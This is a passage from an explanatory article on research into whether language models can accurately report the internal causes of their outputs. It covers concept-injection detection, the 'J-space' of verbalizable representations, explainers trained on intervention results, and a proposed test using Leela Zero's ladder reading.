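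| Any disturbance is enough | Inject random patterns | Detection in 9 of 100 trials, with much stronger injections |

The rate fell sharply when the model had no explanation of the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 answered yes more often with an injection (42%) than without one (20%), but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

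Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking about the causes of an action. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's activations before that word, the model called it intentional. This is good evidence that the report depended on an earlier internal state, but the report was still wrong about what that state caused, because Lindsey had supplied the word in both cases.

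#### Newer work on detection

Researchers haven't settled how models detect the injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a replication in open models by Lederman and Mahowald, who also investigated a simpler mechanism. The injection may lower the probability the model assigns to the preceding text, so that the model detects a mismatch without examining its own state.

Training can make detection much more reliable. According to the same source, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models that detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, counting only concepts left out of training, with no false positives. The low rate for Opus 4.1 may therefore partly reflect a lack of training on the task. It is less clear whether a model that learns to detect artificial injections also gets better at reporting the ordinary causes of its answers.

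### The representations that models can put into words

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* investigates which internal representations a model can report and whether the model also uses them to reason. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The team's method, the Jacobian lens, finds a pattern of activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. The pattern is one that tends to make the model say that word, now or later. To find it, they calculate how small changes in one layer affect the last layer, averaged over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

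J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h stands for the activations in the layer being studied, and h_final for those in the last layer. The model's usual output weights then turn the result into a score for each word. The average separates what a model could generally write about from what it is about to write in one particular text.

Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at a time. The team uses the term "J-space" for the set of activations that small combinations of these patterns can produce. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. When they swapped the "soccer" pattern for the "rugby" pattern, the model's answer changed to rugby.

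They then split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. When the team prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space, the remainder no longer influenced the answer.

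#### Reasoning with the same representations

The same patterns can affect what a model concludes. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step. The swap took effect in earlier layers than a direct swap of the answers did, so the "ant" pattern probably didn't just contain the answer 6.

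The team also found a case that resembles choosing an action for reward. The model read that its last choice had made it happy or sad, then chose between A and B. Its J-space contained words such as "repeat" after it read "happy" and "switch" after it read "sad". Swapping these patterns reversed the choice. If the model drew on the same pattern to report its reason, the report would give a cause of its choice.

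#### When reports and behaviour come apart

The J-space doesn't control everything the model does. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with that for "French":

| Task | Usual response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
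| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model could report that the passage was French while continuing it in Spanish, so its report and its writing must have depended on different representations of the language. In ordinary use nobody would notice, because both representations would indicate Spanish. This is the same problem as the two copies of the coin's position, but in a real network.

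Counting characters gave a similar result. When the team changed the model's representation of a line's length from forty-odd characters to sixty-odd, the model reported a different number but still broke its own lines in the same place. Models may therefore be able to report the causes of deliberate multi-step reasoning more reliably than those of routine behaviour. A model could accurately describe a routine behaviour without drawing on what produced it.

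### Training models on the results of interventions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to predict how interventions affected the original model's answers. In one task, they replaced some of the original's activations while it completed a factual sentence, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. In another, they gave it a multiple-choice question with a hint, and recorded what happened when they removed the hint. These results served as the correct answers for training.

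The table shows how often each explainer predicted the whole result correctly for Qwen3-8B:

| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint task is close to a causal report, because the model has to say whether a particular factor made a difference. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the team had chosen questions so that about half the answers changed. Training therefore greatly improved its ability to identify this type of cause.

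Qwen3-8B also explained itself better than Llama did, but another result makes it less likely that the advantage comes from anything like self-knowledge. When the team trained models to describe what parts of Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2. Closely related models have similar activations, so they can interpret each other's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's own activations are already in a format it can process, while another model first has to learn to translate them. On this view, the advantage comes from the design and doesn't show introspection in the psychological sense.

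For someone who only wants a true explanation, it matters whether the explanation depends on the computation that produced the answer, though it may not matter whether the model introspects. A trained explainer might learn which kinds of hint usually change an answer and predict the result without using that computation. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on introspection leads to "causal bypass", a term that suggests this kind of shortcut. Intervening on the model during training corrected the problem, and the method also worked at other positions in the text.

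Li and colleagues warn that people could come to rely too much on such explanations. They recommend checking them with more rigorous methods whenever a mistake would be serious.

### What an AlphaGo-like agent would need

Without any learning, a program could report part of what caused AlphaGo's move by printing the visit counts that decided it. It is harder to explain why the network rated the later positions as it did.

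Du's experiment on ladders in Leela Zero shows how one could test such an explanation. By altering one channel, Du made the network much less likely to continue a ladder, although the board contained no ladder breaker (a defending stone in the ladder's path). A causal report should now attribute the network's choice to a ladder breaker, which would misdescribe the board but correctly give the network's reason. A commentator with access only to the board would correctly report that the ladder works, but would give the wrong reason for the choice.

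Researchers could try to build a system that passes this test as follows:

1. Give a language model access to the Go network's activations as well as the search record.
2. Alter the activations in many positions, and record which changes affect the move.
3. Train the language model to report those causes in terms that players understand, and keep altering the activations during training.
4. Test it on new positions and new alterations, including some that don't affect the move.

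They would also need to compare it with a language model that sees only the board and the move. If the two did equally well, the reports could come entirely from general knowledge of Go.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a separate language model could learn part of this task, since Llama correctly predicted more than half of the interventions on Qwen. Go would probably be harder because AlphaGo evaluates thousands of positions before choosing a move. Changing one evaluation will often have no effect, so a useful report would have to summarise what many evaluations have in common. For a move like move 37, the system might also have to teach players a new concept before it could name the factor that mattered.

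None of the projects described here has built such an agent. The Frogger networks generate text about a game without access to an agent's decisions. Li and colleagues trained explainers on interventions but applied them only to language models. Ladders would be a sensible test case for combining the two approaches, because Leela Zero is public and researchers already know one internal cause that a correct report would have to mention.
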